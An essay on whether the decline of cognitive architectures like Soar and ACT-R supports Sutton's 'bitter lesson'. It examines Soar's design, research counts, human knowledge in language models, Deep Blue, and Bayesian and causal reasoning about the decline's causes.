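# Is the decline of cognitive architectures evidence for the bitter lesson?

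## What are cognitive architectures, what is the bitter lesson, and what declined?

A cognitive architecture is a program with a fixed, hand-designed set of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's abilities. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which grew out of the psychologist John Anderson's theory of human memory and skill. Newell hoped that a single architecture could serve as a unified theory of cognition, and for a time cognitive architectures were a serious candidate for general AI, meaning software with the breadth of a human mind. Research on general AI now centres on deep learning, in which large neural networks learn most of their abilities from data. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computation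 beat methods that build in human knowledge. The decline of cognitive architectures seems to fit this pattern, but whether it really does depends first on what these systems do when they run.

### How Soar works

Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building. The memories and the basic cycle of thought stay constant across tasks, as floors and rooms do, while the knowledge inside them changes, as furniture does. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, expresses the same idea as an equation in which a system equals an architecture plus variations. Rosenbloom also defines an architecture as a hypothesis about which fixed structures and processes yield a mind, so an architecture is a claim that could be wrong as well as a piece of engineering.

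Most of the well-known architectures store their know-how as production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory, which holds facts about the current situation and goals. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reprints an early example from Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. Such rules don't produce orderly behavior by themselves, so the architecture determines when they fire and what happens when several call for different actions.

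The Soar manual illustrates this with three blocks, A, B and C, lying on a table. The goal is to stack them with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Working memory begins with facts made up of an object, an attribute and a value, such as that an object is a block, that its name is A, or that it sits on the table. Rules fire in parallel wherever their conditions match. One rule infers that a block is clear if nothing is on top of it. Another proposes candidate actions, which Soar calls operators. Because all three blocks are clear, this rule fires six times and proposes six moves (A onto B, A onto C, B onto A and so on).

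Further rules compare the candidates and record preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another, or that the choice makes no difference. When no more rules apply, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. In the manual's version of the program, the six moves count as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. Suppose it picks moving B onto C. A last group of rules then carries out the move by editing working memory to show that B is on C and no longer on the table, and that C is no longer clear. The cycle repeats with the new facts until a rule detects the finished tower and stops the program.

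Choosing moves at random is an inefficient way to build a tower. Soar behaves more distinctively when the programmer deletes the statement that all moves are equally good, as the Soar tutorial does with a water-jug puzzle. Soar then has several candidate moves and no basis for choosing among them, which its designers call an impasse. It responds by creating a substate (older texts say "subgoal"), a separate workspace linked to the original one, where the task is to choose a move. The whole cycle runs again inside the substate. In the blocks example, a program can simulate each of the six moves and find that only B onto C leaves the tower one move from completion. It sends a preference for that move back to the original workspace, the impasse ends, and Soar deletes the substate. A learning mechanism called chunking can save the result as a new production rule, so that the same impasse need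 not come up twice.

An impasse also arises when no rule proposes anything, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. Soar responds the same way each time, and according to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), this lets it plan and break large tasks into smaller ones without a special module for either. For example, "clean the room" can be an operator, but Soar has no rule that cleans a room in one step, so it reaches an impasse. In the substate, it works through fetching objects and throwing them away, each of which may open further substates until the steps are simple movements.

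Soar's designers built the memories, the cycle and the treatment of impasses by hand, and these are the same for every program. A programmer then wrote the rules about blocks, also by hand. According to the manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem without added knowledge of this sort. Soar can extend its knowledge by chunking, and later versions also adjust preferences by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and store past experiences, but a person has to supply the initial knowledge.

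ACT-R works similarly but has tighter limits. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird traces most of the differences to purpose: ACT-R exists mainly to model human behaviour, and Soar mainly to build general AI agents. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, while Soar's can grow without limit. ACT-R fires one rule per step, which corresponds to about 50 milliseconds of human thought, while a Soar operator draws on many rules at once. These limits get in the way of building a robot, but psychologists want them because they yield predictions about how long people will take over a task and what they will forget.

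### What Sutton claimed

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers, he says, mostly work as if the amount available to them were constant. If it were, putting human knowledge into a system would be one of the few ways to improve it. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, though, far more computation arrives, and the methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton names two families of method that seem to go on improving in this way, search and learning, and rests the lesson on four historical observations:

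1. Again and again, people designing AI systems have put their own knowledge into them.
2. Doing so pays off at first, every time, and researchers enjoy it.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

The third observation contains a modest claim, that methods relying on built-in knowledge stop improving, and a much stronger one, that such knowledge obstructs progress. The first could be true without the second. Sutton gives some reasons for the stronger claim: time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to apply more computation. He also concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other",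 but says that in practice they tend to. The bitter lesson is therefore a generalisation about how research has gone, so the evidence for it has to come from cases.

The best-known phrase in "The Bitter Lesson" is a warning against "building in how we think we think". Sutton thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects or other agents, are too complex to write down, and that designers should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. People connect this warning with Soar because an architecture that proposes, compares, selects and sets itself subgoals looks very much like a theory of how we think we think.

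But Sutton's essay never mentions cognitive architectures such as Soar or ACT-R. Its four cases are computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and extending the lesson to cognitive architectures is an inference by its readers. That is a larger step than it may seem, because each of Sutton's cases is a single task with a fairly clear measure of success, such as games won in chess. Cognitive architectures had no single agreed measure, and each rested on its own premises, which made them hard to compare even with one another.

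### What the counts show

The number of cognitive architecture projects did not collapse, at least up to the mid-2010s. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that around 300 architectures had been proposed and that at least a third of them were active. They found 195 by name in surveys and online catalogues. From these they chose 84 for close review, each with a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications, and judged 49 of them active. They described the field as steadily expanding.

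These figures somewhat overstate the field's activity. A project counted as active if it had produced one publication in 2016, or if someone had updated its website or code within the previous year, so a single doctoral student could keep an architecture on the active list. The selection also favours projects that had already been successful enough to be applied and published. Still, 49 active projects are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field had died.

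The kind of architecture people were building had changed. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, interest in symbolic designs, which represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, peaked between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s. Most new architectures after 2000 were hybrids that combined symbols with numerical or neural components. Soar itself moved partly in that direction.

Counts of research papers show a much larger shift, though they measure something broader. MIT Technology Review's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019) used papers from the preprint server arXiv, and found that the biggest change was a move from knowledge-based systems, which encode human knowledge as rules, to machine learning. That move was complete by the early 2000s. Neural networks did not become popular again until about a decade later, so the success of deep learning was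 not what drove researchers away from handwritten rules. Deep learning mostly replaced other kinds of machine learning.

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic work, and found 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI. These totals cover all years, so they show the relative size of the two literatures but not when one overtook the other. The search terms are a bigger problem for this report. The symbolic group includes "expert system" and "logic programming" but neither "cognitive architecture" nor the name of any particular one. It also includes "minimax" and "tree search", so the count treats search methods as part of symbolic AI, although search is one of the two approaches that Sutton thinks win.

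So there is good evidence that rule-based AI as a whole lost ground to machine learning. These counts give only indirect evidence about cognitive architectures, which were always a small part of rule-based AI.

### Lost standing and continued use

The decline in cognitive architectures' standing is clearer. Sumers and colleagues, who are sympathetic to these systems and want to borrow from them, say the systems have become less popular in the AI community over the last few decades. They say this is because the systems work only in domains that logical statements can describe and need many rules written in advance. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, but people inside the field have said something similar.

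Laird, who has worked on Soar since its beginning, checked it in 2022 against a list of sixteen capabilities that a general intelligence should have, and judged that it fully had eight. Common-sense knowledge was among those it lacked. After forty years, he wrote, it felt as though "there are essential elements that are still missing", above all the ability of an agent to bootstrap itself from its architecture and some initial knowledge to competence across many tasks. Soar agents did well on specific, well-defined tasks, but even the one that was best at learning new tasks did not get far without close human guidance. Laird's admission of these limits is stronger evidence than a rival's verdict because he is Soar's chief architect. He made it some months before chatbots made language models famous.

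Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that only a small number of cognitive architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, were explicitly aimed at general AI, so not every architecture should be counted as a failed attempt at it. Others dealt with attention, emotion, or narrow tasks such as the visual inspection of surfaces. Even ACT-R has mainly been used to explain psychological data, and advances in deep learning don't make it worse at that.

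Cognitive architectures also remained in practical use. Sumers and colleagues mention their use in robotics, military simulation and tutoring software, as well as in psychology. The best-known military example is TacAir-Soar, which Langley describes as a model of expert fighter pilots in simulated air battles. Soar has controlled more than twenty real robots, and the US Air Force's research office helped fund Laird's 2022 account of Soar.

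Researchers are still publishing on Soar and ACT-R in 2025 and 2026, and much of the new work involves large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. *NL2GenSym* (2025) has LLMs write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language, which addresses the old complaint that someone must write the rules. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) is about using LLMs to translate models built in the two architectures. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) is about checking such models mathematically, using a common outline that researchers drew from Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma. These papers show that the field is active, but they are too few to show how large it is.

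In July 2026, Fan and Lan's *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compared ten cognitive architectures with the software that now manages language models' memory, tools and steps. Fan and Lan call the architectures "historical" and treat them as a catalogue of mechanisms that might be worth reviving one at a time. They say explicitly that they do not propose to rebuild any of them whole. Their approach suggests that cognitive architectures, which researchers in the 1980s expected to be the mind itself, have become a source of parts for systems whose core is a neural network.

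"Decline" here means that cognitive architectures lost their standing as a route to general AI. One explanation, which would support the bitter lesson, is that a mind built from rules and symbols chosen by people was never going to become general, and that more computers, data and programmers would only have delayed the failure. The other is that the projects lacked resources. Small academic groups built these systems on the machines of their day, with little data and few engineers, and nobody has seen what the same designs would do with the investment that deep learning later received. The two explanations are hard to separate. When Sumers and colleagues say that architectures needed too many handwritten rules, they are describing both a flaw in the design and a shortage of people to write the rules.

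## Do the loser and the winner fit the lesson's description?

The bitter lesson describes a contest between general methods that improve with computation and systems into which people build their own knowledge. The decline of cognitive architectures fits this description only if the architectures relied on built-in knowledge and deep learning was a general method. Both conditions are open to doubt. Soar's designers put search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, at the centre of their system, and large language models learn from an enormous amount of human-written text.

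### What people built into Soar

A working Soar program has three layers: a fixed architecture of memories and a decision cycle, the general search and learning that run inside it, and knowledge of a particular task. Of these, the search and learning least resemble the loser Sutton describes.

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *Soar*, treat every task as a search through a problem space, a set of possible situations and the operators that lead from one to another. In the eight puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty square, the situations are arrangements of the tiles and the operators are the slides. A routine task is a search in which Soar's stored knowledge determines the right operator at every step. This scheme produced about thirty standard methods, often with the addition of only a few independent rules. They include hill climbing (repeatedly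 taking moves that improve the position) and the minimax search used in chess programs. AI researchers called these weak methods because they need very little knowledge of the task. The paper closes with eleven hypotheses about general intelligence, including that the weak methods are its basic methods and that chunking is its general way of learning.

Sutton still uses the old term "weak methods". In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what had surprised him in AI. Sutton recalled the long controversy between weak methods, such as search and learning, and "strong" ones that drew on human knowledge. He said the weak methods "have just totally won". By that description, Soar's founders had backed the winner in 1987. But Sutton gave symbolic methods as his example of the strong side, and Soar is symbolic, so it fits both sides of his classification.

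The fixed architecture also contained very little knowledge about the world. Laird points out that Soar has no predefined structure for goals, operators or most of the contents of working memory, and that his group never gave it a large amount of common-sense knowledge. The fixed part of the 1987 system contained none of the ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries that Sutton wants designers to leave out.

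An experiment in the 1987 paper shows how much general search could do with little help. Digital Equipment Corporation's expert system R1 used about 3,300 rules to work out how to fit the components of a computer order into cabinets and slots. Researchers rebuilt part of R1 in Soar. They gave Soar the possible operations and the physical constraints but no advice on which operation to prefer, and it still configured a small order in 1,731 decision cycles (about 29 minutes). Two rules of advice cut this to 243 cycles, and eight more cut it to 150. With chunking on, the version without advice finished in 485 cycles and learned 59 rules, then needed 7 cycles when it ran the same order again.

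Search could therefore replace an expert's advice by using more computation, and learning could eliminate much of that extra computation. This illustrates Sutton's lesson well, except that the figure of 7 cycles comes from repeating an identical order. Laird and colleagues also tested a larger version on fifteen orders, keeping the learned rules from one order to the next. The first pass saved only 14 percent on average. Most of that saving came from reusing rules within a single order. Little transferred between orders, and what did was sometimes harmful. This version already had more handwritten advice, which left less to learn. Many of its handwritten rules also tested for particular numbers when they could have compared two values, which limited how widely the learned rules applied.

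The eight puzzle is a clearer example of learning that depends on a person's choices. When the programmers described the board as a grid of numbered cells, Soar needed 112 rules to store a complete set of move sequences for solving it. When they described the tiles by their positions relative to one another and to their targets, and added a finer test of progress, Soar needed only 61. Rules learned in one part of the board then worked in another. The learning mechanism was the same both times, and a person had found the better description. Chunking makes new rules out of attributes already in working memory, so it could not find that description itself. Laird and colleagues listed the creation of new representations among the things Soar still lacked, and Sutton wants machines to do that work.

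The task knowledge grew large once Soar had to do demanding work. TacAir-Soar, the simulated fighter pilot, has more than 8,000 rules, and as of 2022 nobody had built a bigger Soar system. Rosie, another Soar agent, has learned more than sixty games and puzzles from instructions in ordinary language. But its developers supplied a starting stock of procedures and facts, and Laird says that agents do not learn new tasks from scratch without one. Other cognitive architectures look similar. Bingham, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) want to develop better ones, and in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* they describe most existing ones as "painstakingly hand-engineered by human experts" to explain a small set of psychological phenomena in narrow tasks.

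So the agents that did useful work fit Sutton's description of the loser well, but the general search and learning underneath them fit it badly. It is hard to say which of the two held Soar back. Laird leaves open why Soar has no common sense. It may only need a large body of innate knowledge that nobody has written, in which case Soar had too little human input, the opposite of Sutton's diagnosis. Or its memories and learning mechanisms may be unable to represent or acquire such knowledge, in which case Soar's general methods were not general enough.

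### Is the fixed architecture a theory of how people think?

A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that the fixed architecture also fits the lesson's description, even if it contains no facts about blocks or aircraft. Laird describes Soar's structure as inspired by the human mind. It relies on the hypothesis that a designer can capture how the mind works at a level above the neurons, so most of its knowledge is symbolic. Its decision cycle also resembles how a careful person would describe solving a puzzle, so "how we think we think" seems a fair name for it.

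Whether Sutton's warning covers Soar depends on which part of the essay one reads. In the passage on speech recognition, he complains that researchers tried to make systems work the way they thought their own minds worked. This complaint about process applies to Soar. In the closing paragraph, he objects instead to building in the contents of minds, and he allows designers to build in "meta-methods" for finding them. Soar's founders could say that universal subgoaling and chunking were meta-methods in this sense. Sutton also can't object to fixed parts as such, since his own preferred agent has four of them.

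The reading about contents is better because Sutton gives a reason not to write contents by hand, which is that the world has endless detail. A decision cycle doesn't have to describe the world, so that reason doesn't apply to it. Rejecting the cycle would require a separate argument, for instance that this way of deciding uses computation poorly, and the cycle's resemblance to human introspection isn't one.

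Later versions of Soar fit the lesson's description better than earlier ones. They include a spatial-visual system that represents objects in three dimensions, extracts relations such as "left of", and can simulate a movement to see whether two things will collide. Space and objects are the first two items on Sutton's list of things to leave out. Laird added the system because he thought purely symbolic descriptions lose critical details and are inefficient for processing this kind of information. Over the decades, Soar's designers built in more knowledge about the world, as Sutton says researchers tend to do.

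### What people put into language models

The same questions apply to deep learning, which has a designed structure, a general learning procedure and a source of knowledge. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that a single procedure underlies a very wide range of modern AI. A program compares a neural network's output with a target, adjusts the network's numerical settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The procedure works on language, images and games with much less preparation by hand for each task than chunking needed, so in this respect deep learning fits the lesson's description of the winner.

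Rothschild also insists that scale explains only part of deep learning's success. Vision networks use convolution, a constraint that makes them treat every small patch of an image in the same way. Language models use attention, which governs how information from different parts of a text combines. People designed both. They also had to see that a problem such as acquiring language could be turned into predicting missing words, and Rothschild thinks popular accounts give this too little credit. Sutton's essay also grants that vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Deep learning therefore has built-in structure too, but this structure consists mostly of constraints on how information flows, with hardly any statements about what the world contains.

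The facts come from the training data, and people wrote most of the data used to train language models. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Anna Rogers (2026) argues from this that language models may be a counterexample to the lesson. Rogers separates two readings of the lesson. The "soft" reading says that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The "hard" reading says that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously believe the hard reading, and argues that the success of language models doesn't fit even the soft one.

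The loophole in the title is that Sutton's essay covers the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, but not the knowledge in the material the system learns from. Rogers thinks chess and Go misled readers about this. A program can generate as many games as it likes by playing itself, it can choose which positions to study, and the information it gets is uniform in quality. Text exists only because someone wrote it, and its quality depends on what the writer was trying to do. Text generated by a model doesn't remove this dependence on people, in Rogers's view, because the model learned from them. Scaling up has made AI more dependent on handmade knowledge and has left researchers with less control over it.

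Rogers also describes how developers choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Where a researcher might once have written hundreds of patterns by hand, a developer now samples hundreds of examples of each pattern. The samples cover the common cases without anyone having to define them, but nobody knows which rare cases they miss. The further example of OpenAI's privileged access to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath is weaker evidence. Access doesn't show how the company used the data, and Rogers notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without it.

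AI companies now pay experts to write examples and build tasks for models to practise on after their initial training on text. Labelbox, for example, advertises a "massive network of subject-matter experts" for building environments in which to train AI agents. Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the view that this later stage takes more knowledge engineering than the initial training. "Knowledge engineering" is the old name for getting an expert's knowledge into a rule-based system.

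Rogers is right that language models run on human knowledge, but it is less clear that this makes them a counterexample. Sutton's objection to human knowledge was that it makes a method worse at using computation. A handwritten rule can do that, since its author must choose the symbols, foresee the cases and keep the rule compatible with thousands of others. The people who wrote the text on the internet did none of this for a language model, and adding more of their text gives the learning procedure more data without changing it. Having experts write training tasks is closer to writing rules by hand, because someone decides what the model ought to know. Even then, the expert supplies a problem or an example, and the network learns how to represent the solution.

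### Sutton and Patel on human data

Sutton has not settled which side of the lesson language models fall on. He told Patel that they are clearly a way of using massive computation, at least up to the limits of the internet, but also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and said this would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Yet later in the conversation he called the success of language models gratifying while explaining how simple general principles had won.

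If Sutton's forecast comes true, language models will turn out to be a human-knowledge approach that did well for a time and then lost. Cognitive architectures would then have lost their place to another human-knowledge approach, so their decline would provide little evidence about how such approaches fare against purely general methods.

Patel replied that human data may be a useful place to start. A model that has learned to imitate people has a reasonable first idea of how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and training by reward can build on those. Without that start, it might never succeed often enough to learn anything. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On this view, most future computation may well go into learning from experience, with a language model as the foundation.

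Sutton rejected this. He argued that imitating text gives a model no goal, and that without a goal there is no right answer for prior knowledge to approximate. He set the mathematics results aside because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than learning about the physical world. His stronger argument is historical. He said that in every case of the bitter lesson, researchers could in principle have started with human knowledge and added the scalable method later, but in practice this always turned out badly because people became locked into the first approach. He admitted that this explanation for the failures was speculation. His best example was AlphaZero, which improved on DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo by learning without human knowledge.

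AlphaGo also supports Patel. It learned from human games first, then beat the best players in the world, and DeepMind developed AlphaZero from it. Starting with human data didn't stop DeepMind from removing them later. Go also differs from most of life in that a program can determine with certainty from the rules who has won. So far the evidence favours Patel's view that human data are a workable start, but it doesn't settle Sutton's prediction about the long run.

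### Deep Blue was a mixture too

Sutton's first example is as mixed as Soar. He presents Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a victory for massive search over human understanding of chess. Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, pointed out in notes on the essay that Deep Blue relied on both. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second on custom chips and judged them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of the game.

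One of Deep Blue's features applied to a rook whose file is blocked by a pawn. If the pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn and so leave the file, the rook received about half the value it would have on an open file. Deep Blue's designers said this detail was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. They based many other features on expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost.

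AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, as Sutton would predict. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He also complains that Sutton doesn't say when the methods he calls "ultimately" most effective will win out, so researchers can't use the claim to decide what to do for the next five or ten years.

Deep Blue makes it difficult to sort systems by whether they contain expert knowledge, because it had about as many features as TacAir-Soar has rules. Features and rules aren't strictly comparable, but if Deep Blue counts as a win for general methods, 8,000 handwritten rules cannot be enough to put TacAir-Soar in the opposite category. The difference would have to be in how each system benefits from more computation. Deep Blue's search produced better chess on faster chips without any change to the features. Soar fits Sutton's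 description of the loser only if faster machines could not have improved its agents in the same way.

Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge of a domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Physicists can state the symmetries of their equations exactly, and networks that build in those symmetries do better, but nobody can state common sense that exactly. If Rezende is right, a program meant to have the breadth of a human mind is a more promising case for the bitter lesson than chess was.

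### Which reading the comparison can bear on

The decline of cognitive architectures cannot support the hard reading of the lesson, that scale alone is sufficient. The systems that replaced them used large amounts of computation, but they also used networks that people designed, text that people wrote and tasks that experts prepared.

The soft reading, as Rogers words it, doesn't fit well either, because it requires one side to rely on computation instead of human knowledge, and both sides relied on human knowledge. They differed in how they put that knowledge into a form the machine could use. Soar's programmers chose the symbols and wrote the rules, and chunking worked with those. A language model's developers collect the text, and training finds the representation.

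That leaves a narrower version of the soft reading, in which knowledge that researchers encode by hand loses in the long run to knowledge that a general method extracts from data. Sutton seems content with a claim about this modest. He agreed when Patel suggested that the lesson is only that handcrafting scales much worse than computation, not that it fails. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy. The comparison between Soar and language models does bear on this version, most directly on the handwritten rules and symbols. It provides much less evidence about Soar's cycle of choosing, getting stuck and setting subgoals, because in the systems that declined, that cycle nearly always ran on symbols that people had chosen.

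## How much can the decline show by itself?

The two explanations of the decline differ on what would have happened if someone had offered the builders of cognitive architectures the same compute, data and engineering effort that deep learning later received. The design hypothesis is that the architectures would still have lost their standing as a route to general AI. The resource hypothesis is that they would have kept pace with deep learning.

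Both hypotheses are hard to test because they are about something that never happened. Hooker (2020) faces the same difficulty in *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how the available tools help decide which research ideas succeed, because it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The practical alternative is to ask how well each hypothesis fits what did happen.

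The design hypothesis is also narrower than the bitter lesson. Soar might have failed because of a flaw peculiar to Soar, such as a poor learning mechanism, and a different hand-built architecture might have done well. Evidence for the design hypothesis therefore supports the bitter lesson too, but less strongly.

### A worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a Bayesian approach in which we judge a hypothesis by how probable it makes the evidence. To compare two rival hypotheses, we use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. We should then update our odds by multiplying them by this ratio.

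Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Under the design hypothesis the decline was almost certain, say 95 percent likely. Under the resource hypothesis it was also likely, say 80 percent, because the architectures did not get the resources, and projects that lack resources tend to fade whether or not their designs are good. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability of the design hypothesis from 50 percent to about 54 percent.

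Raising the 95 percent to 100 would lift the final belief only to 56 percent, while lowering the 80 percent to 40 would lift it to 70 percent. The history of neural networks is a reason to keep the 80 percent high. Hooker points out that most of the algorithms behind deep learning existed decades before researchers widely accepted it, and blames much of the delay on unsuitable hardware. Someone in the 1990s who took the low standing of neural networks as proof of a bad design would have been wrong. One case can't establish a percentage, but it does show that a good design can be neglected for a long time.

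A second observation that is twice as probable under the design hypothesis as under its rival would double the odds to about 2.4 to 1 and raise belief in the design hypothesis to about 70 percent. It would shift belief far more than the decline did because its probability differs more between the two hypotheses. An example is how much faster rule-based systems ran on parallel hardware. The speedup should be small if the design could not use more computation, and large if the design was only short of computation.

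The second observation also has to be new information. A fall in the number of papers about Soar would not qualify, because anyone who knows about the decline already expects fewer papers, whichever hypothesis is true.

### Where the shortage came from

The example doesn't include the cause of the resource shortage, which matters. If outside events took resources away from cognitive architectures, the shortage is a confounder, because it accompanied the hand-built design and hurt its chances but wasn't caused by it. If the design kept resources away, the shortage is a mediator, one of the ways the design led to failure.

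The best-known outside event that might explain the decline is the second "AI winter", a period of shrinking funding and interest. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) places it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after the market for expert systems (rule-based programs like R1) collapsed. Cognitive architectures had a different purpose but also ran on rules, and a funder who had lost money on expert systems might have turned down anything similar. If that happened, it would be right to adjust for resources, for instance by comparing only projects with similar budgets and machines. Otherwise, we would blame Soar's design for the effects of lost funding.

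Resources could instead be a mediator. If a bigger computer doesn't make a rule-based agent more capable, its builders have little reason to ask for one and funders have little reason to pay for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this some general support. It attributes long-run progress in AI to large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, but adds that not all approaches benefited equally from the extra resources. If resources are a mediator, adjusting for them would remove part of the effect being measured.

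A primer for physics education researchers, *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), illustrates this with numbers. A factor X raises an outcome Y by 0.48 units, 0.35 directly and 0.13 through a mediator Z (X raises Z by 0.2, and each unit of Z raises Y by 0.65). A researcher who holds Z constant will find only the direct effect of 0.35. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for anything that comes after the cause under study is almost always a bad idea.

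Tests of the bitter lesson are especially prone to this error, because most of the long-run harm Sutton describes goes through computation. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that when an effect passes entirely through a mediator, adjusting for the mediator makes the effect vanish. If the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, adjustment can exaggerate the total effect or even reverse it.

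In their simulated example, women with more education have a 2 percentage point higher risk of breast cancer, but adjusting for smoking widens the difference to 13 points. Education makes these women less likely to smoke, and the adjustment removes that protective effect from the comparison.

Sutton's account has the same structure. Built-in knowledge helps a system directly, at least at first, but also makes it worse at using computation. A historian who compared Soar only with learning systems that ran on equally small machines would miss that harm, and could conclude that hand-built designs are better even if the bitter lesson were entirely true.

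For this reason, the two hypotheses refer to the resources offered to a project, not the resources it uses. Designs offered equal resources can still use them well or waste them. Unfortunately, it is much easier to find out what a project used than what it could have had.

Both stories are probably true to some extent, and the same event can fit either one. Suppose expert systems failed commercially because handwritten rules were brittle, and Soar lost funding as a result. That loss would be bad luck for Soar, since other people's programs caused it, but it would also be a consequence of building knowledge by hand. It would therefore be right to adjust for the loss when judging Soar, but wrong to do so when judging the bitter lesson.

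### Did they enter the race?

Sutton recalls that when Deep Blue won, many computer-chess researchers objected that brute-force search "was not how people played chess". He treats this as sore losing, which seems fair for programs built to win at chess. The same objection would be a serious defence of ACT-R, whose main purpose is to explain human behaviour, because a psychological model that made human mistakes at human speed would be a success even if it lost every game.

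Few cognitive architectures aimed explicitly at general AI, which further weakens the evidence from their decline. A program that psychologists built to predict reaction times was almost certain not to become a general AI, whether or not its design could have used more computation. If the probability of that failure is 98 percent under the design hypothesis and 97 percent under the resource hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the failure barely favors the design hypothesis. Most architectures therefore provide almost no evidence, and the useful sample is a handful of projects.

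Soar belongs to that handful. Its founders published hypotheses about general intelligence in 1987, long before anyone could know how the project would turn out. The timing matters because a team whose project has failed can decide afterwards that it had a different goal. Still, Newell also hoped for a unified theory of human cognition. Effort spent on matching human behaviour was not available for making Soar more capable, so its divided aims are weak evidence for the resource hypothesis.

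### Cases chosen in hindsight

The bitter lesson also has a selection problem, because Sutton knew how his four cases had turned out when he chose them. Some philosophers of science hold that evidence used to construct a theory can't support it, because the theory was bound to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the use-novelty criterion and notes that others reject it as wrong-headed. The criterion seems reasonable here, since Sutton says he based the lesson on these four cases.

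By this criterion cognitive architectures are better evidence than Sutton's own cases, because his essay doesn't mention them. But the people who now cite them also know the outcome, and could have picked other cases. Sutton's cases all have clear measures of success, whereas *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) observes that most organisations find it very hard even to define their objectives. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He also says that algorithms based on human understanding had brought far more progress in factoring large whole numbers than faster chips had. He argues that if we exclude such examples because they aren't AI, then AI comes to mean whatever hand-built methods are bad at, which makes the lesson true by definition.

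One remedy is to sample cases without looking at how they ended. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, attempted something like this with papers from CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. They drew a random sample of about 200 papers for each year from 2005 to 2024, nearly 4,000 in all. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper a score from 0 to 10 on five questions:

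- Does it rely on learning from data more than on human engineering?
- Does it rely on search more than on hand-designed heuristics?
- Would the method keep improving with more computation?
- Is the method general?
- Does it rest on mathematical and computational principles, as opposed to imitating human cognition or biology?

Yousefi and Collins added the five scores to measure how closely each paper followed the bitter lesson. They then checked, separately for each year, whether papers with higher scores had more citations.

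The average scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise in the same way, although Sutton gives search and learning equal weight. Papers with higher total scores had significantly more citations in 12 of the 20 years and significantly fewer in none. The relationship was steepest for papers from 2017, when each additional point out of 50 was associated with about 20 percent more citations. But the total score explained less than 5 percent of the variation in citations in most years, and at most 17 percent, in 2015.

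Yousefi and Collins acknowledge that no human experts checked the scores, that the models were given only titles and abstracts, and that the papers came from a single conference. The models could also be repeating a familiar account of the field, since their instructions explained the bitter lesson and their training data dates from after deep learning's success. Citations measure attention, which can follow fashion as well as results. Computer vision is one of Sutton's four original cases, so a random sample of vision papers doesn't address how the fields were chosen.

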